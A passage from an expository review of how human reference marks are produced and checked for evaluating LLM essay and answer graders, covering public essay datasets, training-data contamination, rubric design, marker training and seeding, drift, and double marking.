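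Existing marks can also serve purposes other than measurement, such as encouraging students. Yoo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DREsS*, collected 2,279 essays from English courses at a South Korean college, each marked by the student's own teacher. They attribute the shortage of low marks to teachers' reluctance to discourage students. If a model gives these essays lower marks, it may be too harsh, or the teachers may have been generous to encourage their students. Each essay had only one marker, so Yoo and colleagues could not measure agreement. The 11 teachers' marks had similar distributions, but this is limited evidence of agreement, because two teachers can give the same average mark and still disagree about which essays are good.

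Existing marks could still be used in principle. In Xiong and colleagues' pools, two trained markers had already marked every answer, and they agreed exactly on about 91% of them. The model's 60% to 79% on these answers is clearly short of human performance, a conclusion that the data from OpRaise and the bioscience study could not support. Agreement of 91% is high for story writing, so it is worth checking whether the second marker could see the first mark.

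Before using existing marks, a researcher should find out how many people marked each answer, whether they worked blind, whether the records include each person's mark or only the final one, and whether the final mark includes a penalty for lateness. Routine marks from a single marker are good enough for choosing a sample and for rejecting a grader whose marks are far off. To claim that a grader marks as well as people do, researchers need fresh, blind double marking of at least a random part of the sample.

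### Public collections of marked essays

Researchers without access to a university's or an exam board's records mostly use public collections. The best known comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. According to *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025), the collection has 12,980 essays on eight prompts by pupils in grades 7 to 10. At least two people marked each essay, and the correlation between their marks ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the prompt. If a model's marks had a correlation of 0.7 with one marker's, that would be higher than the correlation between human markers on one prompt and well below it on another.

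A much-publicised 2012 study of the ASAP data claimed that automated systems marked essays as accurately as human readers. Les Perelman, a specialist in the teaching of writing, objected in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner* that the data did not support this. Half of the samples were one-paragraph responses about literature or reading comprehension, and the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses only the four ASAP sets that consist of real essays.

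Yoo and colleagues say that non-experts gave the marks, while Sunkavalli calls the markers trained. Both could be right, since a person can learn to apply a rubric without having taught writing. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that in some of the sets the final mark is the sum of the individual marks. A 2 and a 4 then give the same total as two 3s, so the total alone doesn't show whether the markers disagreed. Six of the eight sets had only an overall mark, so other researchers later added marks for separate qualities, such as organisation and word choice, under the name ASAP++. For most of those essays the new marks came from one person, who Yoo and colleagues say was not an expert either.

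Newer collections fill some of the gaps. PERSUADE 2.0 and ELLIPSE both came from the Feedback Prize, a later series of competitions described in The Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI*. The table's details on PERSUADE 2.0 come from *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, and those on ASAP 2.0 come from *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025).

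| Collection | Essays | Writers | What it adds to ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE 2.0 | over 25,000 argumentative essays on 15 prompts | US pupils, grades 6 to 12 | labels for the parts of each argument and how effective they are; details of each writer |
| ELLIPSE | 6,483 essays from a standardised test | English learners in the US, grades 8 to 12 | essays by language learners; ethnicity and family income |
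| ASAP 2.0 | about 25,000 argumentative essays based on sources | US secondary pupils | consistent rubrics, the source texts and details of each writer |

Researchers can use information about the writers to check whether a grader is harsher on one group of pupils than human markers are. A grader needs the source texts to tell whether a pupil has understood a passage or copied it.

The collections differ in what their markers recorded. For PERSUADE, two experts independently labelled the parts of each argument, and a third settled their differences. ELLIPSE gives each essay an overall score and separate scores for six aspects of language, including grammar and vocabulary. ASAP 2.0 has a score for overall quality. The original ASAP is older but still useful because it includes the two markers' separate marks, which Sunkavalli uses to compare models with a second human marker.

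### Have the models already seen these essays?

The ASAP essays have been available since 2012, so a model may have been trained on them and their marks. AI researchers call this problem contamination.

Other public tests also commonly end up in models' training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Llama 2, a model from 2023, that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions. According to the same paper, people quickly copy new test sets into other datasets and discussion forums, which makes them hard to keep out of later training. ASAP essays have been copied this way, although the competition's rules forbid redistributing them. Yoo and colleagues' DREsS collection includes thousands of samples from ASAP and ASAP++, with the marks converted to a new scale.

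There is little direct evidence on whether models have memorised marked essays. Sunkavalli gave models the first 150 words of essays from ASAP and from a Brazilian collection, asked them to continue, and measured how much of the continuation matched what the pupil had written. Sunkavalli also included synthetic essays that the models could not have seen before, for comparison. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection showed signs of memorisation.

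That is mildly reassuring, but Sunkavalli treats the test as weak. A model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, and the test checked for exposure to the essays, whereas exposure to the marks is the greater worry. There is some indirect evidence about the marks, because on three of the four ASAP sets the models' marks were less accurate than a second human marker's. That would be surprising if the models had simply memorised the reference marks. Exposure could still have given them a smaller, undetected advantage, and newer models may have been trained on more of this material.

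A better test would compare how well a model grades the public essays with how well it grades new essays that answer the same prompts and were marked by the same kind of markers. If the model did clearly better on the public ones, earlier exposure to them would be the likely reason. Until somebody does this, public collections are best used for developing instructions and comparing methods, and the final test should use answers that have never been online.

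When answers are kept private, outsiders cannot re-mark them. Corsi and colleagues are not allowed to publish their essays, because the students consented only to the project's own use and the questions belong to exam banks still in use. They have released the human and machine marks and measurements of each essay's language. Other researchers can use these to repeat the calculations, but they cannot read a disputed essay and decide whether the model's mark or the examiner's was more accurate.

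## How is a rubric written so that experts apply it in the same way?

A well-worded rubric prevents many disagreements between markers, but not all. In *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, Pinot de Moira compared rubrics for extended answers and found that most of the variation in reliability came from the quirks of individual answers.

### The main forms

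A points rubric lists the points that earn credit, usually one mark each. It suits short answers, where the rubric's author can predict most of what good pupils will write. Bramley (2009) points out in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* that markers still have to find each point in the answer and recognise it when it is worded differently.

A levels rubric describes several levels of quality, each with its own band of marks, and the marker chooses the level that best fits the answer. AQA, one of England's exam boards, tells markers in *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019) to start at the lowest level and move up until the description matches the answer. An answer that is mostly Level 3 with a little Level 4 material goes near the top of Level 3. The marker then compares the answer with exemplars to decide the exact mark. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2023)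 for a GCSE physics paper combines points for short answers with levels, each covering two marks, for extended ones.

In holistic marking, the marker gives one mark for overall quality. This is quick and lets markers reward unusual strengths, but markers may value different things. In the Durham physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had five people mark sets of short essays out of 100, with guidance on relevant content. The average gap between two markers was 6.8 marks, which is more than the standard deviation of all the marks (6.1). Two markers' rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.05.

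Trait marking gives separate marks for separate qualities. Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008), in *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, analysed 1,913 questions and sub-questions from five exam boards, along with their rubrics. One business studies rubric had four marks for analysis and four for judgement, so markers knew how to mark an answer that was strong on one and weak on the other. A geography rubric on glacial lakes had one column for explanation and another for communication, but no rule for combining them, so two markers could agree on both columns and still award different totals. Pollitt and colleagues prefer a single scale written for the specific task. For a question on the causes and effects of cliff erosion, the steps might be description, incomplete explanation and complete explanation.

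### One question, two rubrics

Suppose a business studies paper asks pupils to explain why a supermarket might sell milk for less than it paid for it, for four marks. A points rubric might give one mark for each of these, up to four:

1. Cheap milk brings customers into the shop.
2. They buy other things while they are there.
3. The profit on those things covers the loss on the milk.
4. The shop takes customers from its rivals.
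5. Customers come to think of the shop as cheap.

A levels rubric for the same question might be:

- Level 2 (3 to 4 marks): explains how losing money on milk can leave the shop better off.
- Level 1 (1 to 2 marks): gives one or more reasons without explaining how they leave the shop better off.

One pupil writes:

> People always need milk so they come in for it and end up doing the rest of their shopping there. It beats the other shops and makes the place look cheap.

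Using the points rubric, both markers award points 1, 2 and 5 and refuse point 3, because the pupil doesn't mention profit. They disagree about "beats the other shops". Marker A thinks this only repeats that the price is low and gives a total of 3. Marker B takes it to mean winning customers from rivals and gives a total of 4.

Using the levels rubric, the two markers disagree about whether the pupil has explained anything. Marker A gives 2 because the answer doesn't say that the other shopping makes up for the loss. Marker B gives 3, reasoning that a pupil who describes customers doing the rest of their shopping there clearly understands how the shop gains.

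The gap is one mark in both cases, but the points dispute is easier to settle because one ruling on "beats the other shops" covers every similar answer. The levels dispute is about how much a marker may infer from what a pupil has written, so it will recur throughout the pile in answers that are worded differently. The rubric's author could require pupils to state explicitly that other sales cover the loss, but that would turn part of the levels rubric into a points rubric.

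The two forms also reward different pupils. A pupil who writes "More customers, they buy other stuff, takes people off other shops, looks cheap" earns all four marks under the points form but no more than two under the levels form. A pupil who explains fully how the rest of the shopping pays for the milk, but gives no other reason, could get full marks under the levels form but only three under the points form. The author has to decide whether the question tests knowing several reasons or being able to explain one before choosing a form.

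### From first draft to frozen text

Pollitt and colleagues recommend deciding what the task should assess, predicting the answers, writing the rubric and only then wording the question. They call the set of all possible answers the outcome space. Good answers that nobody expected are the difficult part to plan for. They suggest thinking through the question as an anxious borderline candidate would, to find some of these answers in advance.

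They also warn against using a perfect answer as the rubric. Real answers look poor beside it, so markers rarely award the top level.

The next step is to try the draft on real answers. Two or more people mark a few dozen of them blind, then go through every disagreement to find its cause. The rubric needs changing if both markers read the same sentence and the rubric allows either mark, but not if one marker missed the sentence. The trial answers stay out of the final test, as do any other answers used to make adjustments.

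Suppose one pupil in the trial writes that the milk goes out of date tomorrow, so getting 20p for it is better than pouring it away. This is a good reason, but it is not among the five points. A strict marker gives it no marks, while a generous one has to decide how many to give. The team could add it as a sixth point, but a rule would also cover other unexpected answers: "Accept any other reason why the shop is better off selling at a loss. One mark for the reason and one for explaining the gain."

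Pollitt and colleagues prefer rules to lists for this reason. They show three rubrics for the meaning of "deforestation". One accepts only "removal of trees", and another also accepts cutting down, burning and destroying. The best one gives one mark for removing trees and two for an answer that also conveys the scale, such as clearing a whole forest. Markers can apply that distinction to wording the rubric's writer did not anticipate.

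AQA follows a similar cycle. A panel of teachers comments on the draft before the exam. After the exam, examiners read some real scripts and meet to rule on answers that the draft did not cover. An examiner who later finds an unusual answer must refer it to the lead assessment writer.

A team making reference marks should freeze the rubric's text at that stage, before the reference marking begins. If the rubric keeps changing, markers will apply different rules on Monday and Friday, and a model that uses the final version will seem to be wrong about Monday's answers. The one exception is for answers that nobody anticipated. The marker refers such an answer to a senior examiner for a ruling, and someone records the ruling in a dated log. That person also looks for earlier answers that the ruling affects, so that the markers can correct the marks. If markers need a ruling every few answers,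 the rubric was not ready, and it is better to stop, amend it and start the reference marking again.

### A rubric rewritten partly for the model

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full set of revisions. The paper tests a system that comments on first-year students' proofs at Imperial College London. Three co-authors, all students who had taken the course, wrote 65 solutions, some with deliberate mistakes. Each solution received two independent marks from 0 to 5, and one author reviewed every disagreement and settled the final mark.

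The rubric went through four versions:

1. The original used phrases such as "some correct elements" and "significant mistakes", which overlapped, so that neighbouring marks were hard to tell apart.
2. The next separated major from minor errors, made the criteria for each mark mutually exclusive and added examples.
3. The third cut each mark to one strength and one limitation, partly to make the rubric easier for the language model to interpret. Gohr and colleagues found that this improved the model's marking.
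4. The last simplified the format further, and they used it for the final evaluation.

The two human marks were identical for only 21 of the 65 solutions (32%) and differed by two marks or more for 18. Their correlation was 0.49. Gohr and colleagues don't give separate agreement figures for each version, so nobody can tell whether the rewriting helped people to agree.

Markers can still disagree about how to apply the final version. A solution with "small logical steps omitted" gets 4, one with "insufficient justification" gets 3, and one with "non-trivial properties used without proof" gets 2. If a student uses a property of the integers without proving it, a careful marker could defend any of the three. In an earlier study that Gohr and colleagues cite, four professors who marked six proofs had the same difficulty, differing more over how serious a mistake was than over whether there was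 one. A general rubric can't settle that, but a ruling for each question can, for example by giving no more than 2 to a proof that assumes the property it was meant to establish.

Gohr and colleagues also used some of the same solutions to develop their grading system and to test it. In the system, one model writes comments on a solution and another turns the comments into a mark without seeing the solution. They tried fewer than 20 sets of instructions for the second model, gave it comments written by people, and chose the set whose marks correlated best with the human marks. They argue that this did little harm, because the later tests used other comments and they had tried so few sets. They also acknowledge that they had used 32 of the 65 solutions while developing the system's instructions. The system's best configuration had a correlation of at least 0.57 with the final human marks,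 but this is not an independent test on those 32 solutions.

Keeping fresh answers for the test solves this problem only if the rubric behind the reference marks has not been adapted to the model. Suppose a model doesn't award point 3 of the milk rubric unless the pupil uses the word "profit". The developers could change the model's instructions or change the rubric to require the word. If they change the rubric, the human markers will start withholding the point from the same answers as the model, and agreement will rise even on answers nobody has seen before. The model will not have improved, and pupils who understood the idea but didn't use the word will lose a mark.

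A model's mistakes can still lead to changes in the rubric. They may be an easy way to find overlapping criteria, which are bad for people too. But the reason for each change should come from what the question is meant to assess, and the people who decide should not know how it would affect the model's score. Once the text is frozen, developers can write a shorter version for the model, provided they test it against marks that people gave with the original.

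### Should markers and model have the same information?

Yeadon and colleagues' physics study shows how much the reference answer matters, because the models had the same information as the human markers for some tasks but not others. The 22 academics who had set the university exam questions marked the answers, while the models marked them without solutions. For the school and textbook questions, the three human markers had a reference answer, and the models marked both with and without it. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the individual models and the human marks.

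| Task | What the markers had | What the models had | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | their own question | question | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions | question and reference answer | question | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions | question and reference answer | question and reference answer | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Short essays | guidance on content | guidance on content | −0.10 to 0.05 |
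| Scientific plots | the plot and a 0 to 5 scale | the same, plus the student's preceding work | 0.84 to 0.91 |

Only the two rows for school and textbook questions isolate the effect of information, because the answers and the human marks are the same in both. Giving the models the reference answer cut their average error by a tenth to nearly a half, depending on the model. The lower correlations on exam questions may be partly due to the missing solutions, but those questions were also longer and harder, and each answer had only one human mark. On the plots, the models had more information than the markers, so their good results do not show how well they would do with the plot alone.

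Extra information can make a model look better without making it a better judge, as the essay results show. When the models were given five marked sets of essays as exemplars, they ranked essays as poorly as before, but the average error of their combined mark fell from about 13 marks to 3, well below the average gap between two human markers. The models had learned roughly what marks people give, which is enough to get close when most marks are in the 60s.

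Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, had a similar experience with a system they built to write a rubric for each Australian exam practice question from official syllabus documents. For one economics question, the system produced separate criteria and then combined them into three bands of marks. On 37 test questions, however, GPT-5 matched a tutor's marks more closely when it received only the syllabus and five marked examples. The tutor had worked under time pressure and made a few errors, so a closer match with those marks does not necessarily mean better marking.

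The materials that markers and the model should receive depend on the claim being tested. Researchers who want to claim that a model marks as well as people do should give both the same question, rubric and rulings. Researchers who want to know how the model would perform in use should give it whatever it will have then, and give the markers whatever produces the best reference marks. Durham does not release its exam solutions, so testing models without them was realistic. But such a test measures the model together with the materials it was given, and a poor result may be due more to the missing solution than to the model.

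If human markers and the LLM must have the same information, it is better to give the LLM the official rubric than to withhold it from the markers, as Yeadon and colleagues did. Even with the same documents, the markers may know more than the LLM. Gohr and colleagues ran their system on the course's own model solutions and found that most of its objections came from missing context, such as which earlier results students were allowed to use. A marker who has taught the course already knows this. Writing such conventions into the rubric, along with any rulings the markers agreed on orally in a meeting, gives the LLM this context and also helps markers who are new to the course.

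### How tight should a rubric be?

Tighter rubrics go with higher agreement. Bramley compared examiners' marks with those of the team leaders who re-marked samples of their work, on 1,012 questions from 38 exams taken in 2006. Agreement was higher on questions with one precise answer than on questions with a points rubric, by about three percentage points for one-mark questions and about ten for those worth five to nine marks. Agreement was also lower where the rubric listed more creditworthy points than there were marks, as the milk rubric does.

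Long answers also bring more disagreement because they need more decisions. With points rubrics, the examiner and team leader agreed on 96.7% of one-mark questions. If every mark were a separate decision with the same chance of disagreement, they would agree exactly on about 82% of six-mark questions (0.967⁶). They actually agreed on 85%.

For questions worth ten marks or more, examiners agreed more with levels rubrics than with points rubrics. This is weaker evidence for levels rubrics than it seems, because the long levels questions came mostly from a few subjects. Bramley also suspects that team leaders changed an examiner's essay mark only when they seriously disagreed with it.

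A rubric's author can always raise agreement by accepting fewer answers, but Bramley shows that this can make marks a worse measure of what pupils know. If a question asks for two types of rock, the rubric has to allow any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. Asking for two types other than igneous leaves exactly two right answers and should raise agreement. But a pupil who knows only igneous and sedimentary now gets one mark instead of two for the same knowledge. Pollitt and colleagues found this fault in a real rubric, which listed only beech as an answer to a design and technology question asking for a hardwood commonly used in children's toys.

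The opposite fault is to end a list of acceptable answers with "any other relevant answer" and leave markers to decide what is relevant. A rule that defines what makes an answer acceptable is usually the best compromise, because it lets markers accept unforeseen answers and gives them a reason to reject bad ones.

A rubric that is too strict may do more harm when a model applies it than when a person does. Yeadon and colleagues looked for answers that people gave full marks and all five models gave zero. They found nine when the models had no reference answer, including a conversion that came to 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. They found 12 when the models had the reference answer, even though it reduced the opposite error, where people gave zero and every model gave full marks, from 13 cases to two. The models seem to have used the reference answer as a template, and some correct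 answers did not fit it. A rubric for a model should therefore state the tolerance for rounding and say that other correct methods earn credit.

Markers can agree closely even when a rubric is too strict, because they will all reject the same good answers. To check for this, the team can ask a subject expert to pick out the good answers in a sample without using the rubric. If several of those answers would get few or no marks under the rubric, the team should loosen it before finalizing it, even if the markers then agree a little less often.

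## Who should mark, and how are markers trained and checked?

Even with a clear rubric, markers need to know the subject and practise on real answers before their marks count. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) sets out how to find, prepare and supervise them. (A constructed response is one that the candidate writes or speaks instead of choosing from a list.) The document is professional guidance, and the figures in its worked examples are invented, so it shows what a careful testing organisation tries to do but not how well the methods work.

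### Choosing exemplars

The work starts with exemplars, which are answers whose marks experts have already agreed. Training, qualifying tests and monitoring all depend on them. ETS wants exemplars at every mark, showing different ways of earning it. For the pondweed question, one three-mark exemplar might explain the bubbles and ignore the levelling off, while another does the reverse. The set should also reflect the range of candidates, for example by including answers from people writing in a second language. Several experts have to agree on each mark, and ETS asks for a record of their names and qualifications.

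*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) gives a model instructions that specify a basic set of exemplars, with two or three typical, uncontroversial answers at each mark. Each middle mark has three answers, one near the top of its range, one in the middle and one near the bottom. Markers can learn the standard from this set, but it does not prepare them for odd answers. ETS therefore also wants exemplars of off-topic and unusual answers, and training in when to pass an answer to someone more expert.

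### Recruiting, training and testing markers

ETS lets each testing programme set its own minimum requirements for markers, which may include a level of education, knowledge of the subject and teaching experience. It also recommends recruiting from groups that are under-represented among markers, because a wider range of perspectives can reduce bias. Training covers the rubric, the marking software and the markers' own possible biases, and markers repeat it after a long break.

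Markers then take a qualifying test, in which they mark answers that already have agreed marks and must reach a set level of accuracy. Li and Ng (2026), in *ICLE++*, used a test like this to choose markers for 1,006 essays by university students learning English. More than 30 undergraduates applied, attended a training session with a writing instructor and marked sample essays. Li and Ng hired the six whose marks were closest to the expected ones.

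Two of the six markers scored each essay, and their marks for overall quality had a QWK of 0.81. But for 21% of essays, their marks for the clarity of the thesis differed by more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Nobody had settled beforehand how to mark a thesis that was clear but only implied, so even good markers disagreed, with some giving it high marks and others not. The markers thought that more marked examples in training would have helped.

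A short qualifying test lets many weak markers through. Suppose markers pass if they give the agreed mark on at least eight of ten answers. Someone who does so 90% of the time in the long run has a 93% chance of passing. Someone who does so only 70% of the time has a 38% chance, or 62% if allowed a second attempt, as is common. With 30 answers and a pass mark of 24, the weaker marker's chance on the first attempt falls to 16%, while the better marker's rises to 97%.

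ETS also wants evidence that doing well on the test predicts accurate marking afterwards. This is hard to collect because people who fail never go on to mark, so ETS suggests a special study in which they also mark.

### Seeding, step by step

Qualified markers can still make mistakes, so ETS recommends checking their work as it happens. Sometimes a supervisor re-marks a few of a marker's answers, but that compares the marker with only one other person's opinion. Seeds are a better check because experts have settled their marks in advance. Rhead and colleagues describe how English exam boards use them:

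1. Before live marking begins, senior examiners choose some candidates' answers and give each one a definitive mark.
2. The marking software slips these seeds into ordinary markers' piles, typically at a rate of about 5%, or one answer in 20.
3. The marker marks the seed without knowing that it is one and without seeing the definitive mark.
4. The software compares the two marks. If they differ by no more than a set tolerance, the marker carries on.
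5. If the difference is larger, the board may give the marker guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking.
6. Whatever the marker gave, the candidate receives the definitive mark.

Some boards seed single questions, and others seed whole scripts. Rhead and colleagues' data on 11 subjects contain about 11.8 million marked seeds.

The Welsh exam board WJEC (CBAC in Welsh) has examiners mark eight seeds (answers with agreed marks) for each question and gives them more throughout live marking, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. An examiner who gets too many wrong has to stop, discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark further answers before returning to live marking. The board may permanently exclude an examiner from marking a question. When examiners mark whole scripts in the traditional way, the team leader reviews ten scripts at the start and later 25 from the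 first third of the pile. The board can then accept the examiner's marks, adjust them or have a senior examiner re-mark the scripts.

Seeds catch large errors more easily than small, steady ones. If the tolerance on the pondweed question is one mark, Marker A's 3 fails against the definitive 5. But a marker who gave every answer one mark too few would pass every seed. If that person's marks became the reference, an accurate LLM grader would look one mark too generous. Supervisors should therefore look at each marker's average difference from the definitive marks, and not only at how often the marker falls outside the tolerance. (Statistical methods can also correct for severity afterwards.)

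Detecting a poor marker with seeds also takes time. Suppose a marker is outside the tolerance on a fifth of all answers. If one answer in 20 is a seed, the marker will mark an average of 100 answers before failing a seed, and about 20 of those marks will be bad. A good marker who is outside the tolerance on only 5% of answers will also fail a seed about once every 400 answers, so a single failure is weak evidence that a marker is poor. At one seed in 20, a team making reference marks for 300 answers would give each marker only 15 seeds, and should use more. In one of ETS's invented examples, people who mark only once a year get one seed in every ten answers.

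Stopping a bad marker doesn't repair the marks already given. ETS asks organisations to decide in advance when they will invalidate a marker's work. They may check a sample of it, or discard the marks and have someone else mark the answers. With reference marks, the people who make this decision should not have seen the model's marks. Otherwise they might discard a marker's work because it disagrees with the model's.

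### What ETS asks of marks used to judge a machine

ETS applies all these practices to human marks used to build or evaluate an automated system, and wants the evidence collected before anyone uses the marks. The marks should measure what the test is meant to measure, be relevant to the candidates whose work the system will mark, and be reliable. If they are relatively unreliable, the organisation has to consider whether it can defend using them.

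ETS's reason is that a system built to predict human marks can be no better than the marks themselves. This is right about errors that markers share, but too strong for random errors, which partly cancel out when a system learns from thousands of marks. If an LLM grader does not learn from the marks, poor marks limit only what a test can show about how well it grades.

ETS wants evidence that markers agree, that they reason as the rubric intends, that they mark unusual answers accurately, and that marks on one task predict marks on similar tasks. It adopts this list from the researchers Bennett and Zhang. All of this should hold across important groups of candidates. Agreement alone is not enough, because two markers who both reward long essays may agree closely without reasoning as the rubric intends.

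### What does expertise buy?

English exam boards treat a principal examiner's mark as more accurate than an ordinary examiner's. Seed scripts can be used to test this, because many ordinary examiners mark the same scripts as the senior ones. The exam board OCR has data on 10,786 seed scripts from 724 GCSE, AS and A level papers sat in the summers of 2015 to 2018, each marked by at least five ordinary examiners. One way to compare the marks is by how well they predict the candidates' results in other exams. The table gives the average correlations between the marks and those results.

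| Subjects | Papers | Definitive mark | Average of ordinary examiners' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 302 | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern languages | 33 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Others, including humanities | 389 | 0.744 | 0.771 |

The principal examiner's definitive mark predicted other results clearly better than one ordinary examiner's mark, and slightly better than the average of two. The average of three or more ordinary examiners' marks tended to predict them better than the definitive mark did.

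Results in other exams are only an indirect test of how accurate marks are. Ordinary examiners might respond more to signs of general ability, such as fluent writing, which would make their marks better at predicting those results but no more accurate. A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels out individual errors, which also fits the larger gain in subjects with essays, where examiners differ most.

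The result should hold for essays and other long answers that call for judgement, but it matters little for short factual ones. It covers only trained professionals, so it isn't evidence for using amateurs. A team that wants to estimate an essay's true score could reasonably use three trained markers instead of one senior examiner, though a senior examiner would still need to rule on the rubric. If most markers disagree with a seed's definitive mark, the senior examiners should review it.

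Research on untrained judges mostly uses pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two essays. In *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, Crossley, Kim and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 400 essays with a holistic rubric and non-expert crowd workers compare the same essays in pairs. The researchers judged 92% of the crowd's ratings sufficiently reliable, and the workers' alignment with the overall ranking was 67.9%. But the crowd's ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.40, so each accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. Either the difference in expertise or the difference in method could explain the low correlation.

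A smaller study kept the method the same. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot recruited 37 people through the website Prolific to compare 50 essays by learners of English, which a group of linguists had already compared. Only about a quarter of the Prolific group had graded learners' writing before, against 70% of the linguists. A statistical model used the 370 comparisons to place the essays on a scale. The chance that a judge prefers an essay at position a to one at position b is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), so an essay one unit ahead is preferred 73% of the time.

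The two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The low, medium and high grades that markers had already given using a rubric accounted for 53% of the variation in the crowd's ranking. This is much higher than Crossley and colleagues' 16%, but the task was easy because the essays ranged from beginner to advanced. Thwaites and colleagues warn that crowds need more comparisons when the essays are closer in quality. The software also chose which essays to pair based on earlier results, which tends to inflate estimates of reliability.

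Groups of markers can also produce similar rankings for different reasons. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) asked crowd workers, linguists and trained markers to comment on their choices between 25 essays. From the comments, the researchers concluded that the groups' scales were not equally valid as assessments of the writing.

Crowds may therefore be useful for ranking general writing quality over a wide range. They are unlikely to do as well on the pondweed question, because someone who knows no biology cannot tell whether a fluent explanation is right. A ranking also doesn't show how many marks an answer earns under a rubric, so somebody still has to turn the ranking into marks.

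### Drift, and who marks which answer

Markers' standards can change over time, which ETS calls drift. To detect it, an organisation can mix old answers in with new ones and compare the old answers' new marks with their original ones. In one of ETS's invented examples, markers re-mark 2,000 old answers on a scale from 1 to 5. If the answers that originally received a 2, for instance, now average more than 0.25 above or below 2, the change is flagged as possible drift.

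That check can give false alarms at the ends of the scale. Suppose the average mark is 3 and any two markers' marks correlate at 0.8. Answers that one marker gave a 5 will average about 4.6 when another marker grades them, even if standards have not changed, because some of the 5s were generous. It is safer to compare averages across all the old answers, weighted to match the original mix of marks, or to use old answers whose marks several experts agreed on.

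Drift matters even in a two-week project. Suppose the markers mark the answers used to adjust an LLM grader in the first week and the answers used to test it in the second, and become half a mark stricter in between. A grader adjusted to the first week's standard will then look half a mark too generous. Mixing the two sets and marking them in random order prevents this.

ETS recommends assigning answers to markers at random. If a strict marker gets all the essays from one school, an LLM grader that treats every school alike will seem generous to that school. Random assignment spreads the strictness evenly across schools on average, though it doesn't make any marker less strict. ETS also advises hiding information about the candidate and limiting how many of one candidate's answers go to the same marker. This reduces the halo effect, in which a good first answer leads the marker to grade the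 next one more generously.

*I code or AI code* (2026) randomly assigned markers to videos of teaching in early childhood classrooms. Eight people first practised on two rounds of five videos, with feedback after each round. Two of them, chosen at random for each video, then scored the remaining 77. When the set of answers is small, every marker can mark every answer. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three experienced instructors each marked all the answers, using software that hid the others' marks.

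Practical constraints often affect who marks and how. *Exposía* (2026), a collection of students' research proposals and feedback on one another's work, had twelve markers in two groups. One group had instructions to resolve doubts in the student's favour, because grades were at stake. The other marked after the semester, when much of the teaching staff was no longer available, and senior instructors did most of the re-marking. If the second group's marks are lower, the cause could be the first group's lenient instructions, the markers' seniority or a drift in standards over time. Readers can take these differences into account only because the paper reports them.

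### What should a dataset's authors disclose?

Anyone who publishes reference marks should report:

- how many markers there were, how the authors recruited them, and what they knew about the subject and about marking
- what training and qualifying test they had, and how many failed
- how the authors assigned the answers, and what markers could see about the student and about other marks
- any instructions beyond the rubric, such as giving students the benefit of the doubt
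- how the authors checked the marking, and which marks they removed or replaced
- each marker's own marks, with an anonymous code for the marker and the date.

*Enriching the Korean Learner Corpus with Multi-reference Annotations and Rubric-Based Scoring* (2025) is a good example of a paper that describes its markers and their training in enough detail for readers to judge the procedure. The two markers had master's degrees in Korean language education and extensive experience of teaching and marking. In a first training session, they marked five essays from each proficiency level together with the researcher. In a second, they marked alone and then discussed their differences. They then marked the collection independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with kappa. The paper goes too far in concluding that this procedure "ensures" reliable marks, since two people trained by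 the same researcher may share that researcher's mistakes.

Essay-BR, the main dataset in Sunkavalli's 2026 study, is a poor example. It is a Brazilian collection of 6,577 practice essays that students submitted to public correction websites, with marks on five criteria for each essay. Sunkavalli acknowledges that the collection has only one set of marks per essay and no information about who gave them. If a model marks these essays more harshly than the websites did, nobody can check whether a few lenient markers account for most of the difference.

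## What does a second marker add, and how are disagreements settled?

When a second person marks the same answers, the gap between the two marks shows how large marker error is, and averaging the two marks reduces that error. Double-marking a random sample is enough to measure the error, but reducing it in every reference mark requires double-marking every answer.

### Measuring marker error

Suppose two people mark 100 essays, and the differences between their marks have a standard deviation of 2.8 marks. If their errors are independent and equally large, each marker contributes half of the variance, so a single mark typically differs from the true score by 2.8/√2, or about 2 marks. The average difference also shows whether one marker is more severe than the other. But the differences don't reveal errors that both markers share, because those cancel out in the subtraction.

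Marker error can be very large. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024), 28 people graded introductory Java assignments with a shared rubric. They worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 assignments. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.2 for the correctness of the code and less than 0.1 for its elegance, readability and documentation. The recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

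One of the 40 assignments was a repeat. Of the 22 markers who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times, so part of the disagreement between markers came from individual markers' inconsistency.

### How much does averaging help?

Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers. If true scores have variance τ² and a single marker's errors have variance σ², the reliability of one mark is r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). When two equally good markers work independently, the correlation between their marks is also r, because their marks share only the true score.

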